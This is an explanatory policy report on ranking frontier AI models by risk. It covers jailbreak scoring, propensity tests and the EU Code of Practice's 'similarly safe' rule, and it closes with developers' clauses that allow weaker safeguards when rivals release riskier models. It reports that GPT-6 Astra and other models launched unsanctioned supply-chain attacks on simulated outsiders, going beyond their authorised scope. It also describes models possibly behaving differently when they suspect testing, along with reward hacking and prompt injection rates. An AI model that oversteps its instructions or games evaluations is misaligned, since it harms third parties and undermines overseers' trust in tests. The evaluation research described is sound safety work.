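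Ranking models by these ratings would require much more information. Testers would have to search equally hard for jailbreaks in each model, since a model with no known jailbreaks may have had little testing. They would need a rule for combining a model's ratings into one, and the most usable severe jailbreak probably matters more than the average. They would also need to know how long each jailbreak keeps working before the developer fixes it, how capable the model is without its safeguards, and who has access to it. Even then, the ranking would cover only misuse for cyberattacks.

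Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws on three systems that security teams use to assess software flaws. CVSS scores a flaw's severity, EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit it soon, and SSVC uses a decision tree to determine how urgently an organisation should respond. Teams need all three because attackers often exploit flaws other than the most severe one, and even a flaw they exploit may not affect a given organisation. For the same reasons, the model with the worst-rated jailbreak is not necessarily the one a developer should hold back.

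### How readily a model misbehaves

Tests of misuse safeguards measure how well they stop people from getting harmful help from a model. These tests reveal less about whether a model will act harmfully on its own, so testers also measure its propensity to do so.

UK AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a test of this kind. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave each model a difficult hacking exercise with a stated target, usually with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. They counted how often each model, without being asked, attacked outsiders by trying to plant malicious code in software that the target might use (a supply-chain attack). Other AI models simulated all the tools and outsiders,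 so no real system or person was at risk.

Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The gap between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. The test ran 100 scenarios five times each. Even if all five runs of a scenario ended the same way, leaving only 100 independent results per model, the gap would be more than four times its standard error. The evidence for this gap is much firmer than the evidence for the close capability comparisons in the last section.

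The meaning of the gap is less certain. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, so the figures apply to the underlying model rather than the product customers use. Many runs also ended while the model was still trying to create a fake identity, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The instructions also made a large difference. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 (about 8%). That is close to Sol's overall rate with the standard instructions, although the scenarios differ. A tester who gave one model clear instructions and another vague ones could easily rank them in the wrong order.

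In November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported results from the same evaluation for eight models. The team also read the models' reasoning in the runs without a completed attack to see what had stopped them.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
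| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because it predicted that the attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack often. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol and then Astra. A low propensity score can therefore reflect low capability, and adding it to a capability score would then count the same weakness twice.

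Opus 5.5 usually cited scope or harm, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement since Mythos 5 to better alignment, because the later models may just be better at spotting the test.

In 89% of its runs, Astra stated at some point in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol and under 10% for the others. If Astra attacked because it thought nobody real would be hurt, the test overstates how often it would attack outside a simulation. AISI still considered the behaviour worrying, because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and because the attacks broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real. Recognising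 a test could therefore make Opus 5.5 look safer than it is and Astra look more dangerous than it is, which would widen the apparent gap between them.

OpenAI's tests put Astra and Sol in the reverse order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond an authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's result illustrates why that caution was needed. Neither test covers the full range of work people give these models, so neither rate is a general measure of obedience.

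### Dominance gives an order with gaps

A developer who has several measures for two models can first check whether one model dominates the other, meaning it is at least as safe on every measure and safer on at least one. If one does, the developer doesn't have to decide how much each measure matters, because the ranking would be the same whatever the weights.

Developers already make similar comparisons within a single risk area. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes relative capability assessments, in which a developer might check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one it has already evaluated. If so, the developer can infer that the new model probably poses less biological risk. This comparison covers only capability, so a less capable model with much worse safeguards could still have the higher residual risk.

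Sol would dominate Astra if not for one test. Sol looks safer on capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra on long cyber scenarios. Astra also led by 100% to 94% on simulated network attacks and by 100% to 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while the two were nearly level on evasion, at 52% and 51%. AISI's propensity test also favours Sol. But OpenAI's test of authorised targets favours Astra, with 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra, so neither model dominates.

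Dominance becomes rarer as a tester includes more measures. If the measures were independent and two models were equally likely to do better on each, the chance that one would dominate the other by doing better on every measure would be 2 × (½)^*m* for *m* measures. That is 25% for three measures but only about 1 in 65,000 for 17. Real measures are not independent. Models that do well on one hacking test tend to do well on others, so dominance is more common than this within a single kind of measure. It may be less common across capability and safeguards, because developers put their strongest protections on their most capable models.

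The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December, has 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, says it funds these public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control, though it developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes models. The tracker reports each benchmark separately, and different models lead on different benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon best resisted prompt injection (hiding instructions for the model in material it reads), with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

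A partial order can still show when a developer has no safety reason to choose a model over one that dominates it, and which measures prevent a clear answer. For Sol and Astra, further testing would then focus on the conditions under which each model exceeds its authorisation.

### Weighted scores always give an answer

A weighted score avoids these gaps by combining all the measures into one number, but the ranking can change with the weights. Suppose testers rate two invented models, X and Y, from 0 to 10 on capability, weakness of safeguards and propensity to misbehave, where higher is worse. X gets (8, 2, 3) and Y gets (5, 4, 5). With equal weights, Y ranks as worse, averaging 4.67 to X's 4.33. With a weight of 0.5 on capability and 0.25 on each of the others, X ranks as worse, scoring 5.25 to Y's 4.75.

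If the tester always splits the remaining weight equally between safeguards and propensity, the order switches when the weight on capability passes 0.4, even though the models haven't changed. People could reasonably choose a weight on either side of that, and a company that knew the scores in advance could pick whichever gave the result it wanted. Fixing the weights before testing would prevent this, but it wouldn't make them correct. The choice of scale can also change the order, because stretching the capability scale gives capability more influence even if its weight stays the same.

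Adding the measures also misrepresents how they interact. Suppose model Z has no dangerous capability, no working safeguards and a strong tendency to misbehave, so it scores (0, 10, 10). Its equal-weight average is 6.67, the worst of the three models, although it can do no serious harm. Multiplying the scores would give Z a more sensible zero and resembles the calculation for A and B. But multiplying would also wrongly give zero to a very capable model that had never misbehaved in a test, even if its safeguards against human attackers were useless.

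*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, uses fixed weights to score jailbreaks. Its formula gives a weight of 0.25 to the share of vendors affected, 0.15 to the share of models affected, 0.3 to the share of subjects the jailbreak works for and 0.3 to the quality of the output, then multiplies the total by 10. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and has an average quality of 80% scores 6.95. A jailbreak that worked perfectly for every subject but affected only one of the ten models would score 6.65. Someone defending the whole industry might accept that order, but the vendor of the affected model would not, and a release decision is closer to the vendor's position because it concerns one model at a time.

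Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform publishes an index that weighs models' scores on tests of dangerous capabilities against their scores on safety tests, so a capable model with strong safeguards can be rated less risky than a less capable one with few safeguards. Its first report covered models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, 40% of models scored above 80 on safeguards and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 across all the tests. On MASK, an honesty test that Concordia treats as an early warning of loss of control, only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50.

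The wide spread suggests that an index like this can separate the best-protected models from the worst. It is less useful for choosing between two models from a leading developer, since both may score above 80. An honesty score is also a proxy for loss of control, not a direct measure. AISI found that Mythos 5 often attacked in a replay of a real incident, even though it stated when asked directly that the attack would harm a real person. A test based on question answering could miss this kind of mismatch between a model's answers and its actions.

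Shanghai AI Laboratory avoids a single total by assessing each risk area separately. Its safety group, AI45Lab, uses scales for severity and likelihood in areas that include scheming, self-replication and fraud by several AI agents working together. The laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Green allows routine deployment with monitoring, yellow calls for stronger mitigations and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development or deployment. In its first technical report, from July 2025, none of the models assessed, which are now old, reached red in any area. Most were yellow for persuasion, and all were green for cyberattacks. Because these zones are themselves tiers, they can't rank two models that are both yellow in the same area.

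### Estimating the harm itself

Instead of choosing weights, a quantitative risk model estimates how likely harm is and how severe it would be. For cyberattacks, a simple version multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. Now suppose that releasing an AI model would bring in 20 more groups, let each group attempt three attacks a year, and raise the success rate to 8%. The expected harm would be $288 million a year, so the model would add $188 million. Safeguards reduce these increases, and their effect can differ for casual and determined attackers. Capability and safeguards don't need separate weights, because both affect the result through the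 number of attacks and how many succeed.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine models of this kind for cyberattacks in December 2025. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the four quantities above. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, judged what a given benchmark score would mean for each quantity. A computer simulation then combined the estimates and carried their uncertainty through to the result. The results indicated that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, though the effects vary by type of attack.

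The main objection is that the result depends so much on judgement. If each of the four quantities could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were independent, their product could be wrong by a factor of about four. The $288 million could then be anything from $72 million to $1.15 billion. Experts may also share mistaken assumptions. Asking more experts wouldn't correct these, and language models trained on what experts have written could easily repeat them. Risk models are also limited by the benchmarks they use. If two AI systems both get perfect scores, the risk model can't be used to tell them apart.

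Ranking two models is easier than estimating the absolute risk of either because some errors cancel. An analyst who mistakenly doubles the damage per attack will do so for both models, which leaves their order unchanged. Only the quantities that differ between the models affect the ranking. If both models would attract the same attackers to the same targets and differ only in the chance of success, the analyst can concentrate on measuring that chance and doesn't need to estimate the damage from a successful attack. This advantage disappears if one model mainly helps novices launch more attacks while the other helps a few experts cause greater damage, because the order then depends on all four quantities.

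Behaviour is the hardest part to include. Multiplying AISI's 29.2% by the number of times people use Astra would be a mistake, because AISI wrote its scenarios to bring out this behaviour and most users never ask a model to hack anything. An analyst would need to know how often such situations arise in practice, how often the model misbehaves in them and how often other controls fail to stop it. Monitoring of real use, such as Anthropic's checks on Opus 5's outputs, could supply some of this information. Such figures could be used to rank two developers' models only if both developers counted the same kinds of event, among users doing similar work, with monitors that missed about the same share of those events.

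## When does the EU Code treat a new model as no riskier than an earlier one?

Under Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security Chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one if the new model meets three conditions. The developer may then skip some of the checks the Code would otherwise require. It makes the comparison itself, which requires neither weights nor an estimate of harm, and sends its reasons to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models.

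The rule mainly saves work on smaller models. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and it gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them. The saving could matter more as training runs grow. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The chairs who led the drafting cited estimates, in a statement published with the European Commission's text, that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years.

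### Which models can serve as the reference?

A developer can use a model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if it meets these conditions:

- The model has completed the Code's full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received a report on it. Alternatively, the model was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025.
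- The developer knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The exception for older models lets a developer use a reference model that nobody has assessed under the Code. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, were on sale before July 2025. The exception matters less over time, because a new model qualifies only if it scores no higher than a model from mid-2025. It could still cover small, cheap models for some years.

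The second condition rules out most comparisons with a rival's model. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, but assumes this about another company's model only if the developer has everything needed for the full assessment, including the weights. Open-weight models are a borderline case, since anyone can download the weights but the company may not have published how it trained the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, interprets the condition as requiring access to both the weights and the training details.

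A reference model can keep its status even if it later seems riskier, because the last condition concerns only whether its risks are acceptable. A change like Anthropic's, from "very low" to "low" misalignment risk, wouldn't disqualify a reference model if the developer still had good reason to consider the risk acceptable.

### What must be true of the new model?

The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario. If the reference model could only give advice about hacking and the new one can operate computers by itself, the developer would have to consider attacks that the earlier assessment did not cover.

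The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. These benchmarks include tests of general ability and tests specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

Finally, there must be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen. This condition covers changes that the benchmarks miss.

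The benchmark condition is close to dominance, but it covers only capability and allows ties. Two models with identical scores could each meet the condition when compared with the other. A model that fails the condition isn't necessarily riskier than the reference model, and the developer may still release it after the full set of checks.

Developers apply the conditions to each systemic risk separately. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A new model could therefore be treated as no riskier than an earlier one for harmful manipulation but not for cyber offence.

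Suppose a reference model scores 70 on general ability and 40 on cyber ability, and its developer wants to compare three new models with it. None of the new models creates a new risk scenario.

| New model | General ability | Cyber ability | Other known change | Result for cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 68 | 40 | None | Qualifies |
| Q | 72 | 35 | None | Fails, unless the rise in general ability is minor and adds no material risk |
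| R | 68 | 40 | Weaker cyber filters | Fails if the weaker filters could materially raise the risk |

There are two reasons to fail Model Q, even though it is the worst of the three at cyber tasks and so may seem the safest. General ability can help an attacker plan a long operation. Model Q's low cyber score might also come from poor elicitation, in which case its higher general score is a useful warning.

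However, Q might also be the result of good safety work, such as removing attack techniques from the training data while improving everything else. The Code's recitals encourage such targeted methods, such as reducing biological risk while keeping useful biomedical abilities. But unless Q's two extra points count as minor, its developer must do the same checks as for a model that improved at cyberattacks.

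### How small is a negligible margin?

The Code doesn't set numerical thresholds for "negligible", "minor" or "material". It requires the developer to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", so equal scores aren't always enough to treat a new model as no riskier than an earlier one.

Suppose the cyber scores are percentages of tasks solved and each model attempts 200 separate tasks. If both models score 40%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from about −10 to +10 points. The new model could therefore be almost 10 points better than the reference, which is not a negligible difference.

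A developer could instead require its tests to rule out an increase larger than some limit *d*. If both models' true score is 40%, the number of tasks needed per model for an 80% chance of ruling out such an increase, with 95% one-sided confidence, is

*n* ≈ 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / *d*²

For a limit of 5 points, *n* is about 1,200, and for 2 points it is about 7,400. Giving both models the same tasks would usually reduce these numbers, but they are still large for the Code's "light-weight" benchmarks.

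Using many benchmarks creates the opposite problem. As with dominance, each added benchmark makes the condition harder to meet. Even an identical copy of the reference model would probably score higher on at least one of ten benchmarks by chance. Without an allowance for small differences, almost no similar model would qualify, but a developer could also use that allowance to excuse a real increase.

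Benchmarks also leave out the circumstances in which people will use a model. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which examines whether benchmarks can support compliance with the Code, points out that affordances (what a model makes possible in practice) depend on the interface and users as well as the model itself. If a developer gives the new model more tools or many more users, it has to consider those changes separately. METR's template explicitly adds differences in deployment to the last condition.

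For example, in Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5 slightly beat Mythos 5 on some automated biology tests, so it would have failed the benchmark condition unless Anthropic could show that the increases were minor and added no material risk. Anthropic could have cited its small protein-design experiment as evidence for that.

Anthropic would also have had to choose a version as the reference. For comparisons like this one, the Code's glossary defines a model as a single version with its own safeguards. Mythos 5 was available only to trusted partners, and the Code counts limiting access to vetted users as a safeguard, so Opus 5's public release would have been a relevant difference. Fable 5 was also public, but it had stricter biology safeguards than Opus 5. With either reference, Anthropic would have had to explain why the difference didn't materially raise the risk.

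### What does the status change?

If a model is similarly safe or safer with regard to a systemic risk, the main benefit for the developer is that it doesn't have to involve external evaluators for that risk. Developers normally have to arrange for independent external evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk. After release, they must also give such evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including the models' reasoning where available.

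The status also reduces reporting. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. Developers normally have to update the AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months. METR (2025) notes in an updated version of its template that one exception is for a model that is similarly safe or safer for every risk the developer has identified, so qualifying for cyber risk alone wouldn't be enough.

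The developer still has to decide whether the new model's risks are acceptable, maintain suitable safeguards and report serious incidents. It must also explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. METR's template goes further by allowing lighter internal evaluations, but METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code. The Code refers to "exemptions and/or reductions" but does not fully list what a developer may reduce.

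The status records the developer's view that the new model adds no material risk compared with an earlier model the developer already considers acceptable, but it doesn't certify that the new model is safe. If the developer was wrong about the earlier model, it will probably be wrong about the new one too.

Skipping some of the outside tests has practical advantages. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, so testing three closely related models one after another would take about 12 weeks, compared with four for testing only one. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and they may learn more from a new frontier model than from a smaller version of one they have already tested. But outside evaluators are well placed to notice when a developer has wrongly judged a new model to be no riskier than an earlier one, and the rule removes them once the developer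 has made that judgment.

If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete every check it skipped. That is a long time in an industry where Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only 60 days after Opus 5. During those six months, a separate part of the Code still requires the developer to restrict or withdraw a model if necessary once its risks are no longer acceptable. If the reference is involved in a serious incident, the developer may also have to update its report on the newer model within a reasonable time, because the Code counts the two as similar models.

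### Can small increases add up?

Suppose a reference model scores 40 on cyber ability and each new model scores one point more than the last. A developer that compares each model only with its immediate predecessor could dismiss every increase as minor, even though the tenth new model would score 50.

The Code doesn't discuss such chains, but its wording appears to rule this one out. A reference model released after July 2025 must have undergone the full assessment. The rule on lost references describes a similarly safe model as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which implies it hasn't undergone the full version. The first new model therefore couldn't serve as the reference for the second. The developer would have to compare the tenth model with the original, and a rise from 40 to 50 would be hard to call minor.

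A developer could argue that a model has completed the assessment once it has been through every check the Code requires of it, even if it was exempt from others. Each exempted model could then serve as the comparison for the next. The stricter reading, that an exempted model has not completed the assessment, fits the Code better because the recitals call for interpreting every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

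Scores can still rise over time under the stricter reading. The developer could put the tenth model through the full assessment and then use it as the reference for a model that scores 51. This is less troubling, because a full assessment compares the model with the developer's criteria for acceptable risk and normally involves outside evaluators. Those criteria would limit the total increase, as long as the developer didn't relax them. Developers could make any drift easier to see by reporting each new model's difference from the last fully assessed model, including differences they considered minor.

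The AI Office could settle the question in guidance, but no published guidance on Appendix 2 has been found. The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission says works towards consistent use of the Code. On 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how to implement specific measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The Commission could not begin enforcement, including requests for information, until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

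There is also no known published case of a developer using the status. This is only weak evidence that developers don't use it, because the status removes the duty to publish a summary of the model's report. A developer could rely on Appendix 2 and explain its reasons only to the AI Office.

Public test results would let outsiders check part of such a comparison. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents an index that grades models on the Code's four named risks and lets users see the benchmarks behind each grade. Users need the individual results because two models with the same average could differ on a single test, and Appendix 2 doesn't allow averaging. However, the index uses safety benchmarks, and the benchmark condition concerns capability. Outsiders would also need to know how the models' safeguards differ, which the developer may not have published.

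### Similar rules for trains and medical devices

Engineers and regulators used comparisons of this kind long before AI. A French principle found in European railway standards, known as GAMAB, requires a new rail system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Engineers can therefore accept a higher risk from one hazard if they reduce another by at least as much. Appendix 2 is stricter, since model Q's lower cyber score can't offset a material increase elsewhere. AI developers have reason to be more cautious about such trade-offs because they lack the long accident records that rail engineers can use to estimate total risk.

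The closest parallel is the US 510(k) system for clearing medical devices. A manufacturer can get clearance for many kinds of device by showing "substantial equivalence" to one already legally on the market, usually without new clinical trials. Devices already on sale when the system began in 1976 could serve as the starting point for comparison even if no regulator had assessed them, much as AI models from before July 2025 can under the Code. A newly cleared device can also become the comparison for the next one, which can create long chains of comparisons.

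The US Institute of Medicine reviewed this system in 2011 and recommended replacing it, concluding that the process mostly established similarity to earlier devices rather than evaluating safety and effectiveness. It did not conclude that the cleared devices were generally unsafe. However, DePuy recalled one cleared device, the ASR XL metal-on-metal hip implant, in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg showed in 2013 that the implant's chain of comparisons went back more than five decades, through dozens of earlier devices.

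One bad implant doesn't show how often equivalence rules fail, but it does illustrate the danger of long chains of equivalence claims. The Code protects against this danger better than the US device rules do if a new reference model really does need a full assessment. The Code is weaker in another respect, because an AI developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval for its comparison, whereas the US regulator reviews a claim of equivalence before the device goes on sale.

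### The exemption from security duties

The Code has a second comparison rule in Commitment 6, which covers security. A model is exempt from the whole commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one can be downloaded.

The exemption could save a developer a great deal of work. Without it, the developer must protect its model against insiders and against outside groups about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Campos considers insiders especially hard to protect against, because the developer has to assume that any employee might be compromised.

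The Code doesn't specify which benchmarks developers should use for this comparison, or whether the model must be weaker in every dangerous area. Suppose a closed model scores 60 on general ability and 55 on biology, while the best open-weight model scores 75 and 45. The closed model is weaker overall, but a thief who wants help with biology would still have a reason to steal it. The exemption makes sense only if the open model is better in each area where theft could cause serious harm.

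Even then, a stronger open model doesn't remove every reason to secure a closed one. Commitment 6 also covers sabotage, such as tampering with training data. If someone corrupted a closed model that hospitals or banks relied on, the damage would be just as great even if a better model were available to download.

Exempt developers must still maintain safeguards against misuse. But while Appendix 2 requires a reference model's risk to be acceptable, the exemption doesn't require this of the open model. A developer can therefore drop the Code's security measures because a more capable model is already public, even if that model should not have been released.

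## Can a rival's equally dangerous model justify weaker safeguards?

The EU Code's security exemption lets a developer do less to secure its model if another company has released a more capable one. Several developers include a similar idea in their own safety frameworks, where it can also cover safeguards against misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards on their own models may do little to make the world safer.

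### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, while marginal risk is the difference between that total and a baseline, so a model's marginal risk depends on which baseline is used. Suppose the chance of a certain disaster next year will be 4% once a developer releases its new model. The model adds 3 percentage points of risk if the baseline is 1%, but only 0.1 if the baseline is 3.9%.

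| Baseline | Chance of disaster without the new model | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has access to any AI model | 1% | 3 points |
| People have only the AI tools of an earlier year | 2% | 2 points |
| The developer's own last model is the best available | 3% | 1 point |
| A competitor's equally capable model is already available | 3.9% | 0.1 points |

For one of the biology and chemistry tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays the same whatever rivals release, whereas a baseline set by competitors' models, as in DeepSeek's relative tiers, rises with each dangerous release.

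Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined this last baseline in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general but find the competitor baseline unusual. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures on the grounds that another airline had killed more passengers. They mention a partial precedent in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many already study may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

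### What the competitor clauses allow

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has the most detailed clause on this question. If another developer produces a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that risk area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information supporting its claim that they are. Fortune reported criticism of the clause when it came out.

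The clause in effect applies when a rival has "developed or released" such a model, whereas OpenAI's summary mentions only releases. An unreleased model gives outside attackers no alternative to OpenAI's, so OpenAI could hardly argue that its own safeguards had become pointless against misuse.

A rival's model can also influence OpenAI's decisions outside the clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the threshold. OpenAI does not attach the clause's conditions to that judgement, so the group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without OpenAI announcing an adjustment. OpenAI is not known to have announced one so far, and its rewrite of the framework may change the clause.

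Anthropic's position has changed more. Its first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it adopted a broader exception and kept it in the May 2025 version. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the rival.

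In February 2026, Anthropic applied this reasoning to its whole policy in version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing if it could not implement the required safeguards in time. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since falling behind would itself be bad for safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, both have an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

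*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider, points out that earlier versions of the policy always warned that the company might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. But the insider accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had committed to pausing even if others did not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to restore its pause commitments.

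In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but the new version still lets the company adjust the security of a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. The company also wrote in the September version that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

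Meta's February 2025 framework builds the comparison into its tiers by classifying a model as Critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this would exclude two models that could each make the same attack possible, because attackers who lacked one could use the other. The first such model to appear would be Critical until the second arrived. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. They found weaker hints of a competitor baseline at Amazon and at Microsoft, which considers what existing open-weight models offer.

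DeepSeek's December 2026 policy applies the company's strictest rule on publishing weights to models that match or surpass the world's leading systems, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. DeepSeek therefore does not treat an equally capable closed model as a reason for weaker safeguards. This makes sense because people can run a downloaded model without the developer's filters, which stay in place on a closed model.

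### Why extra safeguards might achieve little

Suppose that 100 people try to use a company's model for cyberattacks, and that each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster with the model's full help. Without safeguards, they would cause 0.1 disasters on average. If safeguards stop 95 of them, the average falls to 0.005. But if all 95 then switch to an equally capable rival model with no safeguards, the average returns to 0.1, so the company's safeguards haven't reduced the risk.

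The safeguards still hurt the company's business, because filters block some harmless requests and extra testing delays releases. Customers may leave for the less careful rival, which would then have more money to train its next model. Anthropic made this argument about pausing in version 3.0 of its policy, warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as PC Gamer reported. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

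The argument is valid if the rival's model is as capable, its safeguards are weaker, and every blocked attacker would switch to it. A developer has to establish all of this about a model it does not control.

### Three judgements about a rival's model

Williams and colleagues write that the developer must determine three things: that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. They note that the frameworks do not explain how companies would do this.

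Developers struggle to establish how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not established whether the model needed them. A company knows less about a rival's model and may have to rely on published scores, which can come from different tests or exaggerate the model's ability. Companies can reduce this problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

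A shared measure of progress would also help, but the one OpenAI now favours has limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes the company's proposal to base capability limits on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

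Judging a rival's safeguards is harder still. A tester can see which requests a model refuses, but not whether the company monitors accounts and bans people afterwards. Companies may keep such measures secret so that attackers cannot plan around them. Two companies can achieve similar protection by different methods, so the absence of a particular filter is weak evidence that a rival's safeguards are worse.

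A company can be much more confident that a rival's model is weakly protected if the model is open-weight rather than closed, because anyone can download it, test it without the provider's filters and fine-tune it to remove its refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai published no safety framework for its open-weight model GLM-5.2. A competitor can learn little from this about how capable GLM-5.2 is, but can measure that directly.

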